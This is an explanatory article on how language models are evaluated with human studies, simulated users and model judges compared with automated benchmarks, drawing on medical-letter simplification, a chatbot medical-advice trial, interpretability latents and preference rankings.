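# Evaluating language models with human participants: how it is done, and how it compares with automated benchmarks

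## What a human study measures and how it differs from a benchmark

There are two broad ways to evaluate a language model, which is a program that produces text. In an automated benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of test items and a program scores the answers. A human behavioural evaluation, or human study, is an experiment that uses what people do or answer as evidence about the model. Participants might rate the model's text, work with its help, attempt the same job themselves, or try to make sense of a piece of its inner workings.

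*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for randomised trials, a kind of human study in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. According to the paper, a benchmark assesses a model's output against a fixed test set, while a trial measures how access to AI affects people's behaviour or performance. A model can do well on a benchmark without improving its users' work.

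### One question, answered twice

Suppose a hospital wants to send patients a plain-language version of the letter a specialist writes after an appointment, and is choosing between two models to produce it. The hospital needs to know whether model A's versions are clearer than model B's.

To answer with a benchmark, the hospital collects some letters. These are the stimuli, or items. The task is to rewrite each letter so that a patient can follow it, and the rewritten letters are the responses. Next comes a scoring function, the rule that turns responses into a number. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, surveyed research on plain-language summaries and found that the most popular choice was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

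grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A letter with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 9.9. Cutting every sentence in half lowers the grade to 6.0, even if the letter still doesn't explain any of its medical terms. The last step is to average the grades for each model and check whether the difference between the averages is larger than chance would produce.

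Stoneham and colleagues did roughly this in 2024 with 70 real letters from hand surgery clinics, according to the review by Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), *Large language models and artificial intelligence*. ChatGPT-4's rewrites scored as easier to read than ChatGPT-3.5's, but not significantly easier than the surgeons' own letters. ChatGPT-3.5 made the letters harder to read, raising their reading grade level from 9.2 to 11.3.

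A different scoring function can produce a different ranking. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 320 hospital cases. Each model explained the plan for going home to a simulated patient (a second language model), and a third model scored the conversation. GPT-5.4-mini was the hardest to read by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, at grade 10.57, but it ranked second on the simulated patient's answers to questions afterwards, with 0.674 out of 1. Jang and colleagues call that comprehension score "not a measure of real patient learning".

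The human study can start from the same letters and rewrites, but it adds participants and a participant task, which is what each person has to do. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, ran such a study at a hospital in Mainz. They had ChatGPT simplify five documents (an MRI report, a CT report, a surgical report, a pathology report and a discharge summary). A survey platform then randomly assigned each of 576 patients to one version of one document. The patients rated the text and answered multiple-choice questions about its content, with the same questions for both versions. The responses are these ratings and answers, and the scoring function for comprehension is the percentage correct, which was 82.2% for the simplified versions and 62.2% for the originals. This study compares a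 model's text with a doctor's. A hospital choosing between two models would replace the doctor's original with model B's rewrite and keep everything else the same.

The statistical analysis of a human study needs as much care as that of a benchmark. For the MRI report, Stephan and colleagues found 80.3% of answers correct against 53.7%, and tested the gap with Fisher's exact test, which assumes that every answer is independent. But the 352 answers came from only 88 people, and someone who misunderstood the report will probably get several questions wrong. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reported p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

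The size of the gap depends on the texts and the questions as well as on the model. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) ran a much bigger study at Google, with 4,563 participants and 31 texts on subjects from law to aerospace. Simplification raised the share of correct answers by 3.9 percentage points overall and by 14.6 points on biomedical articles. How much clearer a model makes things can therefore be stated only for particular texts, readers and questions.

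In the Mainz study, the simplified texts scored as easier on the readability formulas, and patients also found them easier. But in another study that Sheldon and colleagues review, most formula scores hardly changed, while patient representatives' ratings of how well they understood the diagnosis rose from 2.61 to 4.41.

### What the participants do

The Mainz patients did two different jobs: they judged the text and they used it. Studies often treat these as interchangeable, and they aren't.

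Judging means giving an opinion of the output. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Preoperative Patient Education in Superior Capsular Reconstruction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five patients who had been through a particular shoulder operation to rate documents about it from three models. Gemini-1.5-Pro averaged 8.8 out of 10 for overall satisfaction and Claude-3-Opus 6.8. A clinic can learn from these scores which document these five patients liked better, but not what they understood from it, since a reader can be happy with a document and still have misread it.

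Participants use an output when they do a task with it that they can get wrong. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 standardized patients, who are people trained to play patients for medical students. Each participant read a hospital discharge letter and a GPT-4 version of it, and after each letter wrote down in their own words what the patient needed to know and do. Two clinicians checked the answers against a prepared list of safety-relevant points. With the GPT-4 version, readers fully reported 45.7% of the points, up from 38.5% with the original, and missed 24.3%, down from 34.8%. A satisfaction rating wouldn't have revealed how much they still missed. Participants can also use the model itself, for instance by solving problems with its help.

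Participants can also do the same task as the model, which provides a human baseline for judging the model's score. In *Enhancing Preoperative Orthopaedic Communication*, four models wrote 48 clinic letters and clinicians wrote another 12, and the researchers scored all 60 with the same understandability checklist. The clinicians averaged 0.72, the same as OpenAI's o1, while Gemini 2.0 scored 0.83. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 32.4% of the papers compared their results with a human baseline.

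The remaining job is to interpret a model's internals, and that one needs some background.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders and latents

Model internals are the quantities a language model computes as it turns input text into output text. The model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each stage of the computation it represents every token as a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations.

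Most of the numbers in the list don't stand for one recognisable thing, such as "this is about cooking". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that an individual neuron, the unit behind one of these numbers, often responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling the mixture apart. It is a second, much simpler neural network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* begins with the ordinary kind of autoencoder, which might squeeze a list of 100 numbers down to 50 and then try to rebuild the original 100. The sparse kind goes the other way. It turns the activations into a much longer list, under the constraint that almost every entry must be zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are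 left. In symbols, with x for the activations and h for the long list:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here σ is a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in h, so it penalises lists with many active entries, and λ sets how heavily. Some researchers drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports an autoencoder of this type with 82,944 entries, of which at most 64 (fewer than one in a thousand) can be active on any one token.

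Each entry in the long list is a latent, a learned direction in the model's internal activity that is active on some inputs and inactive on most. The best-known example, described in the course notes *Sparse Autoencoders*, comes from Anthropic's work on one of its Claude models. This latent is strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, and it even responds to pictures of the bridge. An English sentence about driving across the bridge should activate it, as should a Japanese one about its towers, but not a bread recipe.

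Training doesn't specify what the autoencoder's latents should mean, so someone has to work that out afterwards. A common method, used in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is to give a language model ten phrases on which the latent is active and ten on which it isn't, and ask for a label such as "mentions of dogs". The label is a guess, and for some latents there may be no pattern that a person would recognise. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) skips the label and treats a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from the texts that don't. In its version of intruder detection, where participants pick the one example that doesn't belong, people chose correctly 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The participants were the researchers themselves, so it's unclear how well people who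 don't work on sparse autoencoders would do.

### Validity, reliability and doing the study again

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or property it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, as an example. The property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the score counts exact matches with the right answer. The connection between property, task and score can fail at any point, in human studies as well as in benchmarks. In a pilot, Guidroz and colleagues kept long texts on screen while participants answered questions about them. They concluded that participants might be searching for the answers instead of understanding what they read, so they switched to shorter texts.

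Reliability is how closely a measurement matches when someone repeats it or another person makes it. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a forerunner of DischargeBench, a nurse and a physician each chose the better of two model outputs and agreed 85.7% of the time. Two people picking at random would agree about half the time, so the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures only the agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.857 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Holderried and colleagues' two clinicians reached 0.97 using their prepared list. Liu and colleagues' five patients relied only on their own impressions, and the paper classes their agreement as "fair".

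A measure can be highly reliable without being valid. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the same text the same grade every time, whether or not that grade is a good measure of clarity.

A reanalysis recomputes a study's results from its original data. For the Mainz study, that would mean checking that the patients' answers give 82.2% and 62.2%, perhaps with a statistical test that accounts for several answers from one person. The paper's data statement lists no dataset, so at present only the original team could do this.

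A repeat study repeats the same procedure with new participants. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* comes close to this. It compared a GPT-4 letter with a conventional one among 341 adults recruited online, then again among 791 medical and nursing students. Comprehension was higher for the GPT-4 letter both times, with median scores of 4 against 2 and then 4 against 3. The gap might have been smaller the second time because the students had medical training.

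Many authors use "reproducibility" for reanalysing a study's data, for repeating the study with new people, and for other things too. *DischargeBench* fixes its scoring model's settings "for reproducibility", meaning that the same conversation should get the same score twice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a footnote about the confusion and reserves the word for running the same analysis on the same data, but its first paragraph mentions psychology findings that could not be "reproduced" in projects that collected new data. It's simpler to avoid the word and use "reanalysis" for any work on the original data, with the original method or a different one, and "repeat study" for the same procedure with new people.

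### What a benchmark does well

Benchmarks are cheap and fast. Jang and colleagues put eight models through 320 cases five times each, which makes 12,800 conversations, and a ninth model would need only another 1,600. Arranging that many conversations with real patients would be impractical. Human studies can also take long enough for their results to become dated. Stephan and colleagues generated their simplified reports in late 2024, collected answers between January and June 2025, and published in September 2026. By then, the version of ChatGPT they had tested was long out of date. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) calls human review of outputs within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but says a main limitation is that it is hard to scale.

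Low cost also makes it easy to run each item several times and report how much the score varies, but Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

A benchmark also gives every model the same items under the same scoring rule, and a model released next year can take the same test. Participants are harder to hold constant because they differ from each other and change during the study. Holderried and colleagues' readers, for example, did slightly better on their second letter, whichever version it was, because they had already read about the case once. A model can start every item afresh, but if an item has leaked into its training data, the test is no longer quite the same for every model.

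## Deciding whether a benchmark, a simulated user or a model judge will do

Human studies are slow and expensive, so it's worth asking first whether a cheaper method would give the same answer. Alternatives include automated benchmarks, simulated users and model judges. A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person using the model under test. A model judge is a language model that gives the ratings or choices people would otherwise give.

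A substitute can be useful without reproducing people's scores exactly. If a benchmark always comes out 30 points higher than people's results but puts models in the same order, a hospital can use it to choose between two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough to give to patients. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether the substitute's scores are at the right level and whether they rise and fall with people's.

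### The medical-advice trial

Medical advice provides a clear example of substitutes failing both checks. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help members of the public work out what might be wrong with them and what to do about it. (This is a separate study from the benchmark review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues.)

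Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of the kind people face at home, and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action for each. The options formed a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the team combined their lists into an answer key.

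The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or what they already knew. Participants read one or two scenarios each, chose a course of action, and listed the conditions behind their choice. Data collection continued until every group had given 600 responses.

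The team also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models, 60 times per model per scenario. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, who searched the internet, chose the right action about as often as the people with a chatbot and were better at identifying conditions. They had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, though they still did so less than half the time.

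### Where the right answers got lost

The team searched every conversation for the conditions that came up in it, which makes it possible to see roughly where the loss happened.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Relevant condition came up in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

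Averaged over the three models, the rate drops from 95% in the first column to 69% in the second, and then to under 34.5% in participants' final answers. The drop was therefore larger after a relevant condition had come up than before.

Part of the early loss comes from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Thirty transcripts are enough to identify kinds of problems but too few to estimate precisely how often they occur, and the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

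Missing symptoms probably don't explain all of it. When the researchers queried the models directly, they asked for a list of conditions, whereas some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

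Participants were barely better than chance at telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the answer key, so someone choosing at random from them would have been right 34% of the time. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were right. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

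### Exam questions and simulated users

Could anyone have predicted this without recruiting 1,298 people? Bean, Payne and colleagues tried two cheaper methods on the same scenarios.

The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The team picked 236 questions about the conditions on their answer key and compared each model's accuracy on these with its users' accuracy on the matching scenario. This gave 30 pairs of scores (three models and ten scenarios) for each of the two outcomes. The exam score was higher in all 30 pairs for conditions and in 26 for the course of action. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

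The two scores were largely uncorrelated. If they had moved together, the difference in level would matter less. Some of the lack of correlation may be noise, since 236 questions over ten scenarios is only about 24 per scenario. The comparison is also mostly between scenarios and includes only three models, so it gives little evidence about whether MedQA would rank models correctly.

For the second method, the team replaced the participants with simulated users. A model received the scenario and the two questions, chatted with one of the three assistants, and then answered. The team ran ten conversations for each combination of assistant and scenario, 300 in total. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, better than the real participants on both measures. The 60.7% is well below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone, so the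 simulation reproduced part of the drop, but not where it occurred with real participants.

The researchers fitted a regression line for each model, predicting people's accuracy on a scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that people score 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated users score 10 points higher, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, respectively.

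Slopes below 1 aren't surprising, because in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did, and real people vary much more than that. But slopes around zero mean that simulated users' results on a scenario don't help predict how people will do. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so there could still be a modest relationship that this study was too small to find.

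Simulated users have fallen short in customer service as well as in medicine. In the benchmark τ-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent, and another model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer on the benchmark's 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or vagueness, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave the agents more positive feedback than people did.

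For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks in τ-bench. Agents did worse with simulated users than with these participants on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

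Simulated users can be too optimistic, but the size of the error seems to depend on the task, on who the real users are and on the model doing the simulating. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore probably wouldn't correct it. Working out the right correction would take data from people, and collecting that data would cancel much of the saving.

### Whether newer models close the gap

The medical-advice trial has limits. Its participants acted out written scenarios, so they had no symptoms of their own to describe and no reason to be frightened. The scenarios covered common conditions. Participants used the team's own chat window, which connected to the models through an API. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

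Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the size of the gap today is unknown, though there is newer evidence on parts of it.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) looked at what users leave out. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described their real symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user to get more information, using either a doctor's standard questions or questions they chose themselves. The researchers checked whether each chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the diagnosis a doctor had given. The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one.

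That's encouraging, because a developer can fix at least some of the early loss by having the model ask questions. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded after reading it, and more of the loss in the earlier trial occurred at that later step.

Asking questions might even make the later stage worse. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people on six everyday decisions, in which a model either did or didn't ask clarifying questions before answering. When it asked, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the answer and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. None of the decisions were medical, so the effect may be different for someone worried about a headache.

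People who know the subject do seem to benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin problems as part of their work made 736 paired decisions in a test of a model as a support tool. The model made them more accurate, but they also relied on it in some cases where it was wrong. The researchers hadn't told them that some of its answers or citations were incorrect. The physicians had an advantage over the public because the model already had the full question and they were better able to recognise a bad suggestion.

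A trial much closer to the original finished in July 2025. According to its record on Syfrah (2025), a website of clinical trial records, the target enrolment was 6,360 people in mainland China. Each participant read one of 48 short scenarios and made a first guess, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two answers would show whether the model improved them, but the record contains no results.

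Running a benchmark again on newer models doesn't settle whether the benchmark is enough. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the model to answer with a letter from A to D and stopped it from asking questions, which isn't how people use a chatbot. They ran five newer models on 17 scenarios, both in the exam format and with messages written in the style of a patient. The patient-style messages are more realistic, but the researchers still decided what the patient would mention, and nobody had to act on the reply.

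### The alternative annotator test

Model judges get better results than simulated users. Their task is easier, because they only have to score or label a finished text.

Researchers usually check a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but it's hard to know how much agreement is enough. If two clinicians agree with each other on 70% of letters, then a judge that agrees with them on 70% is doing about as well as a third clinician would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure with a yes-or-no result. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

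Suppose three clinicians and a model judge each label the same 100 rewritten letters as clear or unclear.

1. Leave out one clinician. For each letter, work out what share of the other two clinicians agree with the judge, and what share agree with the clinician who is left out.
2. Count the letters on which the judge does at least as well as that clinician, and the letters on which the clinician does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. Turn the two counts into proportions, and subtract the judge's from the clinician's to get the clinician's lead.
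3. Test whether the lead is significantly smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects the fact that people cost more than a model. The test statistic is

   t = (lead − ε) / (s / √n)

   where n is the number of letters and s is the standard deviation of the letter-by-letter differences.
4. Do the same for the other clinicians, and correct the p-values for having run several related tests.
5. Work out the winning rate, ω, which is the share of clinicians for whom the judge passes. If ω is at least 0.5, the judge can replace the annotators.

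Suppose the judge does better than the first clinician on 10 letters, the clinician does better on 12, and they tie on 78. The clinician's proportion is 0.90 and the judge's is 0.88, so the clinician leads by 0.02. With ε = 0.15, t is about −2.8 and p is about 0.003. If the other two clinicians give the same result, the judge passes with ω = 1.

With 50 letters and the same proportions, p rises to 0.029, which is significant on its own. But if the result is the same for all three clinicians, none of the three is significant after the correction, and ω falls to 0. So the same judge can pass or fail depending on how many letters the clinicians read.

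The result also depends on ε. With ε = 0, the judge in this example fails even with 100 letters, because it does slightly worse than the clinicians. Passing with ε = 0.15 shows only that the judge isn't much worse than a person, though that may be all a researcher needs. It's best to choose ε before looking at the data.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination passed. This shows that a suitable judge often exists, but the more combinations a team tries on the same 100 items, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. It would be safer to test the chosen combination again on new items.

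In the original test, each annotator needs to label a good number of the same items as the others. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It tests whether the members of a panel that includes the model agree with each other about as well as the members of an all-human panel do, and around 100 items are often enough. The paper also lists three limitations that apply to the original test. If the human annotators hardly agree with each other, a judge can pass without its labels meaning much. The test can't detect mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. If groups of people see an item differently, a judge that passes overall may still miss one group's view, so researchers who care about this need to run the test for each group.

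### What different validation samples can support

Researchers who study model internals often use model judges, because a sparse autoencoder has far more latents than people could label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) applies the alternative annotator test to one of these judges. Three graduate students picked which of three sets of texts matched each of 100 feature descriptions (latents are a kind of feature). With ε = 0.15, the judge passed against all three students (ω = 1, p = 0.03).

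This is reasonable support for using the judge on this task with descriptions like these. But all 100 descriptions came from one method, VocabProj. If the judge is used to decide which of several methods writes the best descriptions, the sample should include descriptions from each method, in case the judge scores one method's descriptions higher than people would.

The judge in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a finer scale, rating from 1 to 5 how closely a predicted description of a latent matches a reference description. A 5 counts as a correct match, and the instructions tell the judge to choose 5 if it's unsure between 4 and 5.

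Suppose one annotator rates 100 pairs on a scale like this and gives the same score as the judge on 64 of them. The true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%. It's also hard to tell whether 64% is good, because exact agreement counts a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5, and with one annotator we can't know how often two people would have agreed. A check like this can reveal that a judge is badly wrong, but it isn't enough evidence to replace human raters with the judge.

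Sometimes a study has enough texts but too few models. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences. Trained evaluators rated 60 of them, with three people rating each sentence.

The people ranked GPT-5.1 first, followed by Qwen 3, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R+. The judge's order was Qwen 3, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.1, Command R+, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

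ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60, for which the paper gives p = 0.28. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 21 match the human order at least this well, so a judge that ranked the models at random would have about a one in six chance of doing as well as this one.

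Five models are too few to show whether the judge can rank models. The paper also reports two correlations of 0.90 with p = 0.04, but that p-value comes from an approximation that is unreliable with so few models. Counting the possible orders gives p = 0.08, and only a perfect match would have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The individual sentences are more informative. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't said so explicitly. In another case, a model turned a few words about being a maths teacher into a claim about extensive experience. People gave that 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

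Han and colleagues suggest using the judge to eliminate weak models and leaving the final choice to people. The judge and the evaluators agreed on which two models were the worst, but one of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often stopped in the middle of a sentence, an easy fault to spot. It isn't clear whether the judge would be as good at eliminating a model whose sentences were complete but shallow.

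Model judges do better when people have a clear rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each checked 30 model responses for a particular kind of bad behaviour. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). On this task the judge looks about as good as another annotator. But the figure for agreement between annotators comes from 90 comparisons, so a difference of several points either way would be easy to miss.

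The same judges can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses two judges to score explanations of circuits, which are parts of a model that work together on a task. The judges agreed closely with people on whether the explanation identified the task (κ = 0.86) and on the quality of the description (κ = 0.75), but much less on whether the plan for checking the explanation was sound (κ = 0.48). People also agreed with each other less on that last question, and the paper doesn't recommend the judges' score on it as a headline result. A validation therefore needs to cover each question separately, because an average over all of them would have hidden the low agreement on this one.

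Agreement can also look better than it is when nearly everything gets a high score. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) had five medical experts rate each of 120 simulated consultations, and reports that their ratings were broadly consistent with the automated scores. The experts' median satisfaction was above 4.20 out of 5 in all 32 settings, and on several measures the automated scores were also bunched together. These results support the claim that the consultations were generally acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence that the automated score can distinguish a good consultation from a slightly better one, which is what someone comparing models needs.

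Many validations are smaller than any of these. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compares pairs of explanations for 2,854 documents, and two annotators checked its work on 32 and 24 documents. If a judge and an annotator agreed on 29 out of 32, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. The 32 documents were also divided evenly among four types of case, and eight documents may be too few to reveal that a judge is unreliable on one type.

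A judge may also favour its own answers. A high overall agreement rate wouldn't rule this out if the validation sample contained few of the judge's own texts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a way to test for this in medicine, in which eight models answer the same questions and then each judge all the answers, with the names removed and the order shuffled. Researchers comparing a model from the judge's company with a competitor's should do something similar, or use a judge from a company that isn't in the comparison.

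### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the study is supposed to show.

A benchmark is enough when the claim is about the model's output and a program can check it without knowing how anyone would react. For example, the hospital choosing a model to rewrite its clinic letters can check automatically that each new letter still has every medicine and dose from the old one. Benchmarks are also good for ruling models out. If a model can't name a relevant condition given the full scenario, there's little point in collecting 600 responses from people using it.

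A model judge, with a human check on a sample, is suitable when people could answer the question by reading a finished text but there are too many texts for them to read. Whether a letter explains its medical terms is probably such a question. At least three people should first label the same texts to show how well they agree, because without agreement the judge has no stable labels to match. About 100 texts are a reasonable minimum, and they should include output from every model in the comparison. If two models score close together, the sample has to be larger, since the judge's errors could be as big as the difference. A new judge, a new prompt or a new kind of text needs a new check.

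Breda and colleagues worked this way in their study of symptoms. Clinicians assessed 517 cases, and the team checked a model judge against the clinicians' labels before using it on all 1,228 participants who had reported a diagnosis.

Simulated users need a stricter check, in which real people do a sample of the same tasks and researchers compare the results task by task, because a matching average isn't enough. In the medical-advice trial, simulated users named a relevant condition less often than the models alone and more often than the real participants, but their scores barely predicted which scenarios people would get wrong. Even without this check, simulated users are useful for finding faults in the instructions or the chat window before participants arrive.

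An evaluation needs human participants throughout when their behaviour is part of the result, including what they choose to tell a model, which of its suggestions they believe, and what they do next. It also needs them when researchers want to study reasonable disagreement between people. A program can confirm that the hospital's letter gives the date of the next appointment, and a model judge can rate how clearly it describes the warning signs, but the hospital has to ask patients to find out whether they would know when to come back sooner.

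## Choosing a task that tests a model's outputs

A team can ask participants to judge the model's output, act on it, or do the same task as the model. The hospital choosing between two models could ask patients which model's letter they prefer, give them one letter and ask what they would do if their wound turned red, or have its own doctors rewrite the same letters for comparison. Which model does better could depend on the task.

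### Rating one output at a time

The simplest task is to show people one output and ask them to rate it on a numerical scale. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026) used this task to evaluate German summaries and machine translations. Each participant rated three texts on about 20 scales, which ran from 0 to 6 between opposite adjectives such as "simple" and "complicated". The researchers expected this to take about ten minutes.

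A rating records a participant's impression, and the instructions affect what the participant judges. Pham and colleagues told participants to disregard the content as far as possible and judge the language. They then extracted four underlying qualities from the ratings of translations. They called the largest one precision because it combined scales such as precise–vague and complete–incomplete. A translation could score well on precision and still mean the opposite of the original, but someone who saw only the score's name might think it measured accuracy.

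People also use scales differently. One patient's 5 may be another's 4, so if the more generous patients get model A's letters, model A will look better. Pham and colleagues began with a practice text that was clearly good or clearly bad, and asked participants to reconsider if they rated a good text as bad or a bad text as good. They also discarded answers from anyone who finished within four minutes or gave the same value on every scale. That left roughly 10 to 20 valid ratings per text, so a team using this method should recruit more people than its analysis needs.

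### Choosing between two outputs

If people only have to choose the better of two outputs, nobody needs to decide what a rating of 5 means. But comparing every pair among n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 choices, while rating them takes only n ratings. Ten outputs need 45 choices or 10 ratings, and 100 outputs need 4,950 choices or 100 ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts evaluated paintings both ways. A single choice took about as long as a single rating, but the experts spent roughly 108 hours on choices and 7 on ratings. This hardly matters for a hospital with only two models, because each original letter gives just one pair.

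In the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked participants to choose between models. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant picked a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. After at least three turns, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four qualities. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour, which is £2.25 per comparison, or about £54,000 in participants' pay for the roughly 24,000 comparisons.

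Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of the 28 models, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best. Further down, the order depended a lot on who was choosing. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it was second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

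Some of this movement is chance. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, so a small change could move one of them several places. But the age, political and ethnic groups made similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should affect their rankings about equally. It probably doesn't explain why rankings shifted nearly twice as much with age as with politics or ethnicity.

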